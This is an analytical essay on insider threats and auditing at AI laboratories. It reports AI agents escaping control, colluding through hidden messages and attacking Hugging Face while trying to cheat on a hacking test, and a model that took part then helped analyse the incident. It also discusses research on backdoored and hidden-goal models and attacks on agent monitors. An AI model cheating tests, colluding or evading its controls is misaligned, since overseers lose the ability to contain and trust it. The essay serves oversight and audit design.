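Anthropic argued that theft contributed little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address, such as amateurs using a model to make weapons. The critic replied that someone might steal a model for other reasons and that it could then spread widely. An Anthropic employee who didn't know all the details believed the company did meet its standard, and said it would still treat a theft by an excluded insider as a security incident.

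The public evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic broke its rule. The critic's point about scope is stronger, because a standard that excludes everyone with access to the relevant systems mainly covers the staff who would find theft hardest. However, Anthropic stated the exclusion openly and published the change, and the critic thought most other companies' commitments were worse.

The exclusion was still in place in February 2026. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes a report from that month in which Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

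Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest rules on insiders are among the industry recommendations. Anthropic thinks that once AI can do the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, because a careful company that paused might fall behind careless ones.

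Anthropic's safety roadmap includes a plan to keep central logs of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Meeting this goal would give it a much better record of what insiders do, but logging protects less than rules that prevent harmful actions.

OpenAI's published commitment is broader and less specific. Its framework says that safeguards should withstand malicious actors "either internal or external", according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* credits OpenAI with accepting that a model may need extra protection before release. But OpenAI applies this only to models at or approaching its highest category of danger, and the essay describes the details as vague or missing. The passage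 from Google DeepMind's framework quoted in *Risk Reporting* is about AI models that might undermine human control, not staff. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also agree to protect against insider threats.

Anthropic looks worst in this comparison by number of admitted gaps only because it has said which insiders it can't stop. OpenAI's promise is so general that nobody could show it had been broken. A board or funder would learn more by asking each laboratory which of its employees could take the weights today than by counting admitted gaps.

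*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, the level at which a laboratory should usually be able to stop insiders. That rating seems too generous for Anthropic, given what the company says about sophisticated insiders. Anthropic does have some defences that work against any thief. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that the company had restricted outbound network traffic, which makes it harder for even someone with every permission to remove a very large file.

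### OpenAI's shared code and Anthropic's contractor

Several former employees weren't surprised when OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recorder in its conference room. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Staff took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

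The main complaint was about how much everyone could read. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the same Reuters story, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have put thieves off, but AI agents can now search it for them.

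OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the weights or other critical details of its models. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

Both accounts could be accurate, because the former staff were worried about research insights, while OpenAI's answer is strongest on the weights. OpenAI's actions suggest that it saw room for improvement. According to one of the sources, an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August 2026, before anyone found the recorder. The sources are anonymous, and those who have left may not know how well the newer controls work.

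Search tools create a similar problem. A court filing alleges that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the recorder, used an internal AI tool to find out about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If an AI assistant can read every document in a company, so can everyone who uses it. The assistant should show each employee only what that employee could already open.

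In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that an unauthorised group reached the model that same day through access Anthropic had provided to a third-party contractor. The essay doesn't describe any theft of the model's weights, but the group didn't need a copy of them to use the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict the model.

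A list of Anthropic's own employees wouldn't have included these people. At SL3, any supplier whose staff could reach sensitive material has to be as secure as the laboratory itself. That is hard to verify from outside the supplier, so it may be more practical to give each contractor access that works for one named person on one device and expires after a few days.

### When an insider changes the model

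RAND's security levels deal only with theft, so a laboratory could follow every SL3 rule about copying weights and still let one person change how its model behaves.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reported two unauthorised changes to Grok's standing instructions in 2025. In February, the instructions told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI said an employee had added this without approval. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had got around its review process to change the instructions. It promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok at all hours.

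xAI therefore had a rule requiring review, but its software let someone ignore the rule. RAND insists that it must be impossible to bypass the second approval, even with a feature meant for emergencies. At SL4 a change to the code that controls access to the weights must also wait at least 24 hours, so that several people have time to see it. A similar delay for Grok's instructions might have stopped the May change, which xAI said happened at about 3.15 in the morning.

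Grok's users noticed both changes quickly because they affected so many answers, and xAI could undo them by editing some text. Interference with training is harder to spot. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously" interfering with the training of models in a research project. It said that reports of enormous losses were exaggerated and that its commercial models were unaffected. It later sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The employer's account doesn't establish what the intern did or why. If it is accurate, a junior employee could disrupt other people's experiments for some time before anyone realised the failures weren't accidents.

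A subtler insider would want the training to succeed. He might give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it seemed to work normally but favoured him, his employer or a foreign government when it mattered. Such a model might review code reliably for years but overlook flaws planted by whoever it was loyal to. The loyalty could also spread, because laboratories use existing models to help train new ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* warns that someone who corrupts training data or code could affect later generations of models, and that the damage may be hard to detect. A chief executive could order such a change more easily than an engineer could make one secretly, and staff might assume there was a good reason for it.

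There is no publicly confirmed case of a hidden loyalty in a leading AI model, but researchers have shown that people can hide unwanted behaviour in models and that it is difficult to find. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year research programme, run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, on backdoors. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase.

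One method for detecting backdoors looked for statistical oddities in the weights. It was fast but much less reliable on large, complex models. Another worked backwards from the model's behaviour to find the trigger, and did better but needed far more computing power. Reese and colleagues judged these traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models, partly because the trigger could be an abstract idea rather than a fixed phrase. They also found that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone.

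The programme mostly examined finished models, because many organisations get theirs from someone else and can't see how they were trained. A laboratory investigating its own model has more information, and an experiment at Anthropic suggests how much this helps. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a secret aim and then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it.

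AI companies often train a model using a second model that scores its answers. The researchers wrote fictional documents that described such scoring models as having odd preferences, for example for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model on these documents and taught it to satisfy the supposed preferences, even when this made its answers worse. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing. The four teams knew that the model had some worrying aim, but not what it was, and had three days to investigate.

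Three teams with access to a model's weights and training data found its hidden aim. They could search for the documents that had shaped its behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find the aim.

This is encouraging, but a real saboteur would probably be harder to catch. The teams knew there was something to find, and the aim affected everyday answers, so there was plenty of evidence of it. A loyalty that appeared only when someone mentioned a particular election would leave much less evidence. Four teams are also too few to show how much each kind of access helped. Still, the result is a good reason for laboratories to keep a complete copy of their training data, and a log of every change to it, where the people who train the model can't edit either. Otherwise, an insider could delete the training documents and leave the auditors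 in the same position as the fourth team.

### What the controls cost

The usual objection to these controls is that they slow research. Suppose 30 researchers each make two requests a week, and two reviewers each spend 15 minutes on every request. That takes 30 hours a week, most of one full-time job, which a large laboratory can easily afford. The delay is a bigger problem. If every experiment needed a day's notice, a researcher who usually tries three ideas in an afternoon would need most of a week to try them.

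Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would most harm productivity and culture. These objections are strongest against applying every control to all work. A laboratory can let people run ordinary experiments through an approved interface without asking anyone, and reserve the two approvals and the delay for copying weights, changing a released model's behaviour or editing the access controls. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with internal models more dangerous than any the company has released, and surveying staff about which restrictions they could work under.

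Small organisations would struggle to staff the security team that SL3 requires, which is at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the staff, whichever is larger. A laboratory of 400 could plausibly employ the 24 people it would need, but a safety organisation of 15 would need a security team larger than itself. It would be better off doing its research through the developer's interface and not holding frontier weights.

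A more serious objection is that compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the information and access their work requires, limits what honest colleagues can notice as well as what a thief can take. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Colleagues who know nothing about each other's projects will notice less. At FTX, most employees couldn't report the fraud because only a few friends at the top knew about it. A leader with something to hide could cite security as a reason to keep a safety team away from a model.

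When hundreds of engineers can read the code, as in OpenAI's shared repository, any of them could take ideas to a competitor, but they might also spot a change that shouldn't be there. Splitting up the code makes theft harder but may make tampering easier.

A laboratory can avoid some of this conflict by restricting some things more tightly than others. The weights need the tightest limits, since people can notice wrongdoing without being able to copy them. Training methods are valuable to competitors, so only the people who use them should see the details, but at least one other team should be able to read every change to a model's training. All staff could see a list of the laboratory's models, who approved each major change and whether the safety team has tested each model, without learning how any of the models work.

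Someone also needs the right to look inside every compartment. That person should report to the board rather than the chief executive, be able to read the logs without asking permission, and have no power to copy weights or approve changes. They could pass on much of what they read, so the laboratory should log what they read too and have someone else check that log.

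## Auditing research results and safety claims

Limits on access protect the model weights, but a board also needs a way to check whether claims about a model are true. The researcher who wanted the unfiltered model might, for example, report that it is safe to release. A laboratory can check her results more easily than an outside auditor can check a company's public statements, because the laboratory employs her and can ask for her records, while the auditor usually needs the company's permission to see anything.

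### Two results that nobody checked

The physicist Jan Hendrik Schön joined Bell Labs, the American laboratory that invented the transistor, in 1998. By 2001 he was publishing a paper about every eight days on transistors made from organic crystals and single molecules. Many of these papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature*. Bertram Batlogg, the eminent physicist who had recruited him, co-wrote many of the papers and presented the results at conferences.

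In spring 2002 Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, noticed that Schön's graphs of two experiments at very different temperatures showed identical random noise. Real noise never repeats, so at least one graph had to be wrong. Schön told *Nature* that he had submitted the wrong graph by mistake. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper. Bell Labs set up a committee under the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley. The committee found misconduct in at least 16 of the 24 cases it examined, and Bell Labs fired Schön that September. He admitted mistakes but maintained that he had seen the effects he reported.

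Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data, he said because his computer was short of space. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct but found that neither they nor any other colleague had witnessed his most important results. Other laboratories had tried for about two years to reproduce the work and failed, and many physicists blamed their own technique. A manager could probably have found the problem in an afternoon by asking to see the files behind one graph or to watch one measurement.

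In November 2024, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted a paper about an AI tool for discovering materials. The paper described a large American company that had introduced the tool to 1,018 scientists in random order. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. Two of MIT's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper in the press.

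In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience of materials research took his doubts about the paper to Acemoglu and Autor. They passed them on to MIT, which reviewed the paper confidentially. In May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The student had left by then. MIT cited privacy law and didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell what was wrong with the data or how it came to be wrong.

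Acemoglu and Autor acted properly once someone raised doubts. But their earlier praise for the paper, like Batlogg's conference talks, relied on what the author had shown them. Before praising it, they could have asked the student for a contact at the company. They, or someone with no expertise in economics, could then have phoned the company's research department, on a number they had looked up themselves, to confirm that it had run the experiment and handed over the data.

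### Raw records, random samples and replication

Both cases suggest that an audit should start with the raw records. In AI research, these are every prompt and answer, any scores that people or other models gave the answers, and the versions of the model and code. The laboratory should save them automatically, where the researcher can't edit them. It should also keep runs left out of the paper, because a researcher can mislead colleagues with genuine data by reporting only the runs that came out well.

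Somebody else then picks records at random and checks each one against its source. If a fraction *f* of the records is fabricated, each check has a 1 − *f* chance of picking a genuine record, so *n* checks have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of finding at least one fabrication. If 2 per cent are fabricated, that chance is 64 per cent with 50 checks and 95 per cent with 150.

| Share of records fabricated | 50 checks | 150 checks |
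|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 22% | 53% |
| 2% | 64% | 95% |
| 10% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset, as long as the dataset is much larger than the sample. A laboratory with a million records needs about as many checks as one with ten thousand. At ten minutes each, 150 checks take 25 hours, which is too long to spend on every draft but reasonable for a result used to decide whether to release a model.

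These figures assume that checking a fabricated record always exposes it. If checking exposes only half of them, 150 checks have a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one. The figures also assume that the researcher doesn't choose the sample. If she does, and she knows which records are false, she could hand over only genuine ones, and the checks would find nothing however many records she supplied.

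A random check of a researcher's work only works if it uses some records she doesn't control. Investors who read Eron's prospectuses learned nothing from them because they were falsified, and a researcher who invented a whole dataset could also invent matching files. The checker therefore has to compare some of her records with ones held by someone else, such as the computing provider's bill for the experiment or records of payments to the people who scored the answers. A mismatch could also be an honest mistake, so the checker should first ask her about it.

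Replication comes last because it takes longest and can be hard to interpret. Someone outside the team repeats the experiment from the written instructions, ideally without help from the author. Physicists lost years on Schön's devices because they tried this before anyone had seen the data. Replication is usually easier in AI than in physics, since a second researcher can ask the same model the same questions in a day. The answers will vary from run to run, so she should compare how often the model misbehaves rather than look for identical text. She can't do this if the company has retired the model or won't let her use it.

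If a laboratory required these checks for every result that supports a release, it could apply them to the researcher with the unfiltered model without accusing her of anything. The checks would catch self-deception as well as lying.

### What made pollution auditors honest

An auditor's incentives can make an audit unreliable, as environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. The law required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer.

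*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. About half of 473 plants carried on as before. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements. Technical staff went back to some plants and repeated a sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

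Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 per cent. The new rules made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

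Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same people reported more truthfully under the new one, so Duflo and colleagues didn't need to find more honest auditors. This is much better evidence than the fraud studies offer, because the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new system. But they introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell from the results whether randomly assigning auditors, paying them centrally or repeating their readings had the largest effect. They could also compare an auditor's reading with a second one, whereas a claim that a model "does not pose a significant risk" has no such reading to repeat.

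Auditors are independent if they have no ties that would reward a favourable finding. Such ties can be social as well as financial. Guan, Su, Wu and Yang (2016), in *Do School Ties between Auditors and Client Executives Influence Audit Outcomes?*, found that Chinese companies were more likely to get a favourable opinion when their auditors and executives had attended the same university, especially if the companies were in financial trouble. These companies were also more likely to revise their profits downwards later, and their auditors earned higher fees.

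This seems to conflict with the American study described earlier, which found no significant link between fraud and school ties among a company's own leaders. Friendship may affect auditors more, because their job is to disagree when necessary. Chinese companies may also differ from American ones, and a struggling company might seek out a friendly auditor, in which case the tie would be partly a result of the trouble. The finding is still a good reason to ask auditors about friendships as well as fees.

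### How METR examines AI companies

METR is the evaluator whose methods are easiest to study, because it publishes unusually detailed accounts of them. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work.

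Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and some test data. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability and that METR knew every important fact about what the model could do. A false answer to a direct question is harder to excuse than an omission from a long report. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew better could object.

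Anthropic got one answer wrong when it first described any training pressure on the model's written reasoning as negligible. Such pressure matters because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning might learn to hide its real aims. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It attributed the mistake to miscommunication between its staff. Nothing suggests that anyone lied, but the first version would still have misinformed readers.

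METR also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, which is a good way to catch a misleading answer. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is very little evidence, and a volunteer is probably not the employee with the most to say against the company. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models, and for many other claims it had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith.

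METR has criticised a company that gave it access. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic report on whether Anthropic's models could automate research and development. Anthropic had surveyed staff about how they used the model and counted one missing reply as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and crude to show much anyway. It agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

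METR sometimes tests a company's defences itself, which requires less trust in the company's answers. In early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR lists a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with Redwood Research and which was published in October.

METR takes no money from AI companies and relies mainly on donors, including foundations, people who work at the trading firm Jane Street, the UK AI Security Institute and a pooled fund run by Longview Philanthropy. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR also has a tie to OpenAI through its founder, Barnes, who once held shares in the company. In 2021 she made a legally binding promise to give away 80 per cent of them. She says she would have sold sooner if OpenAI had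 offered more chances to sell.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees and generally charges companies the market rate. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and doesn't let staff evaluate a company in which they have a financial interest. A paid evaluator still has a reason to please a customer who might return, as the Gujarat auditors did. METR is independently funded, but it also has a reason to please companies, because they can stop inviting it. The newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that evaluators who take no money from the laboratories still test unreleased models "at the pleasure of the companies".

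The essay also says that Anthropic's seven founders promised in January 2026 to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which it estimates could come to $37.8 billion. The founders named no recipients. If much of this money went to the funders that support AI safety, an evaluator could depend indirectly on the success of a company it evaluates. METR's ban on donations from AI company employees would be harder to apply to money that had first passed through an independent fund.

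### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, several AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, and two outside research groups published theirs the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave each other messages. Around 700 of them joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for a way to cheat on a test of hacking skill that included impossible tasks.

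When the audited party picks the sample, it can leave out relevant evidence, and this was the investigators' first problem. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and shared 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To find out how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and checked whether their collection included the agent that had written each one. They concluded that well over 95 per cent of the board's activity came from agents in the collection.

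This was a sound use of random checking, because the messages and the transcripts were separate records. However, OpenAI had supplied both, and the investigators relied on its assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them.

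METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. That is probably less of a worry than the terms. OpenAI set the period and questions the investigation would cover, and it could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR and OpenAI had agreed in advance that METR could describe these terms. At the top of its report, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from the removals noted in the text.

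METR also admits that it needs good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after a serious incident. It says these concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors in any industry volunteer this kind of information, and it helps readers interpret the report, though outsiders can't tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

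The investigators' personal ties look less important. Cotra came to METR from Coefficient Giving, and her husband once worked at OpenAI, but neither fact gives her an obvious reason to protect the company.

METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to fix the problem, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't try to confirm it. METR's investigation therefore supports claims about what the agents did, but provides very little evidence about whether OpenAI's managers had told the truth. According to The Decoder, in late July, just before the investigation began, METR had proposed a more regular process in which companies would log every such incident and open the worst to deeper investigation.

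METR's confidentiality rules also limit what outsiders can infer from its silence. METR (2026) restricts the most sensitive information, including which company it is working with, to the researchers directly involved. It also tells staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information. Companies would be unlikely to share secrets without these rules, but an evaluator who says nothing in public may therefore know something worrying.

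### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

A hidden funder can damage trust in a result even if the result is right. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The best models at the time could solve fewer than 2 per cent of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent.

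Epoch revealed around the same time that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding or the access. Epoch's managers said their contract had prevented them from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and accepted that they should have pushed harder to be open with contributors. They added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some of the problems back for its own tests.

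In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved about 10 per cent of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the December model was a different version that used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But nobody outside OpenAI could have settled the question in December. The problems Epoch kept back were a better safeguard than the verbal promise, because a model can't have memorised solutions that its developer never saw.

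The contributors might have worked on FrontierMath even if they had known who funded it, and AI companies are an obvious source of money for such expensive projects. Epoch could have avoided most of the trouble by refusing to sign a contract that hid the funder's name. A funder of safety research can require its grantees to refuse such contracts.

### Proposals for independent audits

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies, and published proposals for these audits with colleagues. They want auditors to examine a whole company rather than one model, with access to computing records, records of management decisions and staff. Because a company can change a model the week after an audit, they also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and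 the conclusion to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

They recommend the lowest of their four levels of audit as a starting point for all developers of frontier AI. According to Fortune (2026), that level resembles the outside testing AI companies already arrange. Companies closest to the frontier should soon move up to the second level, where auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company tells them. Even the second level wouldn't rule out deception by the company.

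Some of the people behind these proposals work for METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI, which could gain influence or income if the proposals were adopted. The AI companies have interests too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the main AI developers, says outside assessments can't replace a company's internal safety work, which is true, since an auditor who visits for a week can't run a safety programme. It supports such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to decide when they are appropriate.

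A more practical objection is that only people close to the field have the skill to audit it. An auditor needs to understand how companies train models to judge whether training could have taught a model to hide its reasoning, and most people who understand this have worked at an AI company or have friends who do. If the rules excluded all of them, the remaining auditors might be independent but easy to fool.

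However, much of an audit doesn't need that skill. An ordinary bookkeeper could have found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey reply as a "no". A phone call could have checked the MIT paper, and any physicist who put Schön's graphs side by side could have seen that the noise was identical. An AI company could use specialists for the technical argument and give the records, dates, contracts and arithmetic to people with no social ties to the AI safety community.

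### Ways to protect an auditor's independence

Disclosing ties is the easiest remedy, and every audit should include it. But, as with Karnofsky's openness about his ties, readers rarely know how much to discount findings because of a disclosed conflict. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was too high. When these advisers disclosed their conflict, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't allow for it enough. The experiment was a laboratory game with small sums, and the effect may be weaker among professional auditors, who have reputations to protect. Even so, choosing an auditor with fewer ties is better than relying on disclosure.

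Rotation means replacing an auditor before the relationship becomes too comfortable. American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's financial audit to step down after five years, and the European Union generally requires such companies to change audit firms after ten. But a new auditor doesn't know the business and may miss things the old one would have spotted. AI also has few capable evaluators, so a company could soon run through them all, and many of them know each other. It would be more practical to rotate the individuals on a team and keep one experienced member each time.

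Brundage and colleagues also propose a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. An auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to judge it leniently. But a long waiting period would shrink an already small pool of candidates and might deter some of the best from auditing at all.

Pooled payment has the best evidence behind it. Companies would pay into a fund, which would choose and pay the auditors, as in Gujarat. The auditors' independence would depend on who controls the fund. If the AI companies ran it together, the auditors would still be working for them. If one of the field's usual donors ran it, the same circle of friends would be choosing the auditors. A government agency or a group of insurers would be more independent.

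Gujarat also had a law that forced plants to let auditors in. A fund could pay METR's staff, but it couldn't make OpenAI admit them. Until a law requires access, companies could commit in advance to accepting whichever qualified auditor the fund picked, and could let a second team repeat a random tenth of the work. A company could still back out, but it would have to do so publicly.

A mixed team is easier to arrange and needs no legislation. It might combine an AI researcher from an evaluation organisation, a forensic accountant and a statistician from an unrelated field. The AI researcher can explain what the others are looking at, and they can ask why she accepted an answer. This works only if the outsiders can record a disagreement in the final report. Otherwise they may defer to her, and the audit will reflect only her opinion. Small safety organisations can afford a modest version,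 such as paying a statistician for two days before they publish an important result.

If a laboratory could adopt only one of these measures this year, the mixed team would probably be the best choice, provided someone other than the chief executive picks its members. Pooled payment could be more effective, but several companies would have to agree to it.

### Auditing the people in charge

A chief executive who commissions an audit can shield himself from it by narrowing its scope, deciding which documents the auditor sees and softening the report before the board reads it. The board should hire the auditor itself, through directors he didn't appoint, and receive the full report at the same time as he does. Brundage and colleagues also want boards to see audits without redactions, even if the public sees only a summary.

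The auditor first lists the specific statements that leaders have made, such as "the safety team finished its tests before we decided to release the model". She then looks for records that those leaders don't control. The test logs show when the last test ended, and the calendar or board minutes show when the leaders decided. If the decision came first, the statement is false, even if the chief executive sincerely believes it.

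The law now requires some of these statements. California and New York require developers of frontier AI to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A company could comply with a weak plan, but an auditor can at least compare the company's actions with its promises. The guide recommends giving regulators details about insider threats in a confidential annex, since a public description could help a thief. The board should also read the annex.

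Staff may know that a statement is false even when no document shows it. It therefore helps to let employees read the company's answers, as METR suggests, and to interview people who haven't seen those answers. The auditor should choose some interviewees at random from the payroll instead of relying on volunteers. Suppose 20 of a laboratory's 400 staff know that a statement is false and would say so in private. One random interview has a 5 per cent chance of reaching one of them, but 20 interviews have a 65 per cent chance of reaching at least one. The auditor should also interview everyone who worked on the relevant test, because they are much more likely to know. Management should not learn who said what.

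Interviews would be less likely to expose a conspiracy of close friends. If only 3 people knew, 20 random interviews would have about a 14 per cent chance of reaching one, and that person might lie. At FTX the few people who knew also ran the company, so an auditor would have had to compare the customers' balances with statements obtained directly from the banks. An auditor checking claims about a model's safety may have no such independent record. The closest equivalent is to run some of the tests herself, on the model the company actually uses, with questions the company hasn't seen.

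A leader can still refuse to give an auditor access. He may have a good reason, since research secrets could be stolen through her laptop, but the company can usually deal with that risk by letting her work on its premises and on its own machines. If he refuses that too, she should tell the board exactly what she asked for and what reason he gave. The board may not learn whether he lied, but it will know which of his statements nobody has been able to check, and it can decline to release a model if the case for release depends on them.

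## Reporting a concern and investigating a colleague

Suppose an engineer notices that the researcher with the unfiltered model has been running it late at night, on questions that seem unrelated to her project. An auditor might not notice this for months. The engineer could tell his manager, who is one of the people who vouched for her. Whether he speaks up will depend on whether the laboratory has given him a safe way to do it, and on what happened to the last person who reported a concern.

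### How often tips uncover fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about fraud cases they have worked on. *Occupational Fraud 2024* covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of them, about three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from customers and suppliers. In the three previous editions, tips uncovered between 40 and 43 per cent of cases.

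The sample covers people whom an examiner identified as having cheated their own employers, mostly through theft, bribery or false accounts. Like the SEC's prosecuted schemes, it leaves out undetected frauds, so tips probably catch a smaller share of all frauds than of those in the sample. The share could also be lower for the betrayals an AI laboratory worries about most. A bookkeeper may notice a strange invoice, but copying a file leaves much less for colleagues to see. They are more likely to notice a falsified test result, because teammates often know how the test really went.

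Tips also depend on people's willingness to give them. Suppose three colleagues notice something wrong and each has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 88 per cent. If the laboratory then mistreats someone who reported a concern, and each colleague's chance of reporting falls to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one reports falls to about 49 per cent.

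### From a report to a decision

A report should go to someone who is neither the accused nor a friend of the accused. The 2018 warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried went to leaders who knew him. A laboratory could name two recipients, such as an independent director and an outside lawyer, and let the reporter choose. Reporters can use an online form to name people who shouldn't see the report and to answer follow-up questions anonymously. In an organisation of 15 friends the recipient has to be an outsider, and several small organisations could share one.

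The recipient should first preserve the evidence, before anyone speaks to the accused. Someone copies the relevant logs and messages, records who has handled each copy, and keeps the case file where the accused can't read it. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's files for his own name. The search should cover only what the allegation concerns, because a search through someone's whole life will usually find something that looks bad. In the researcher's case, the log of her questions to the model might settle the matter in an hour. She may have been running a test that her manager had approved and the engineer hadn't heard about.

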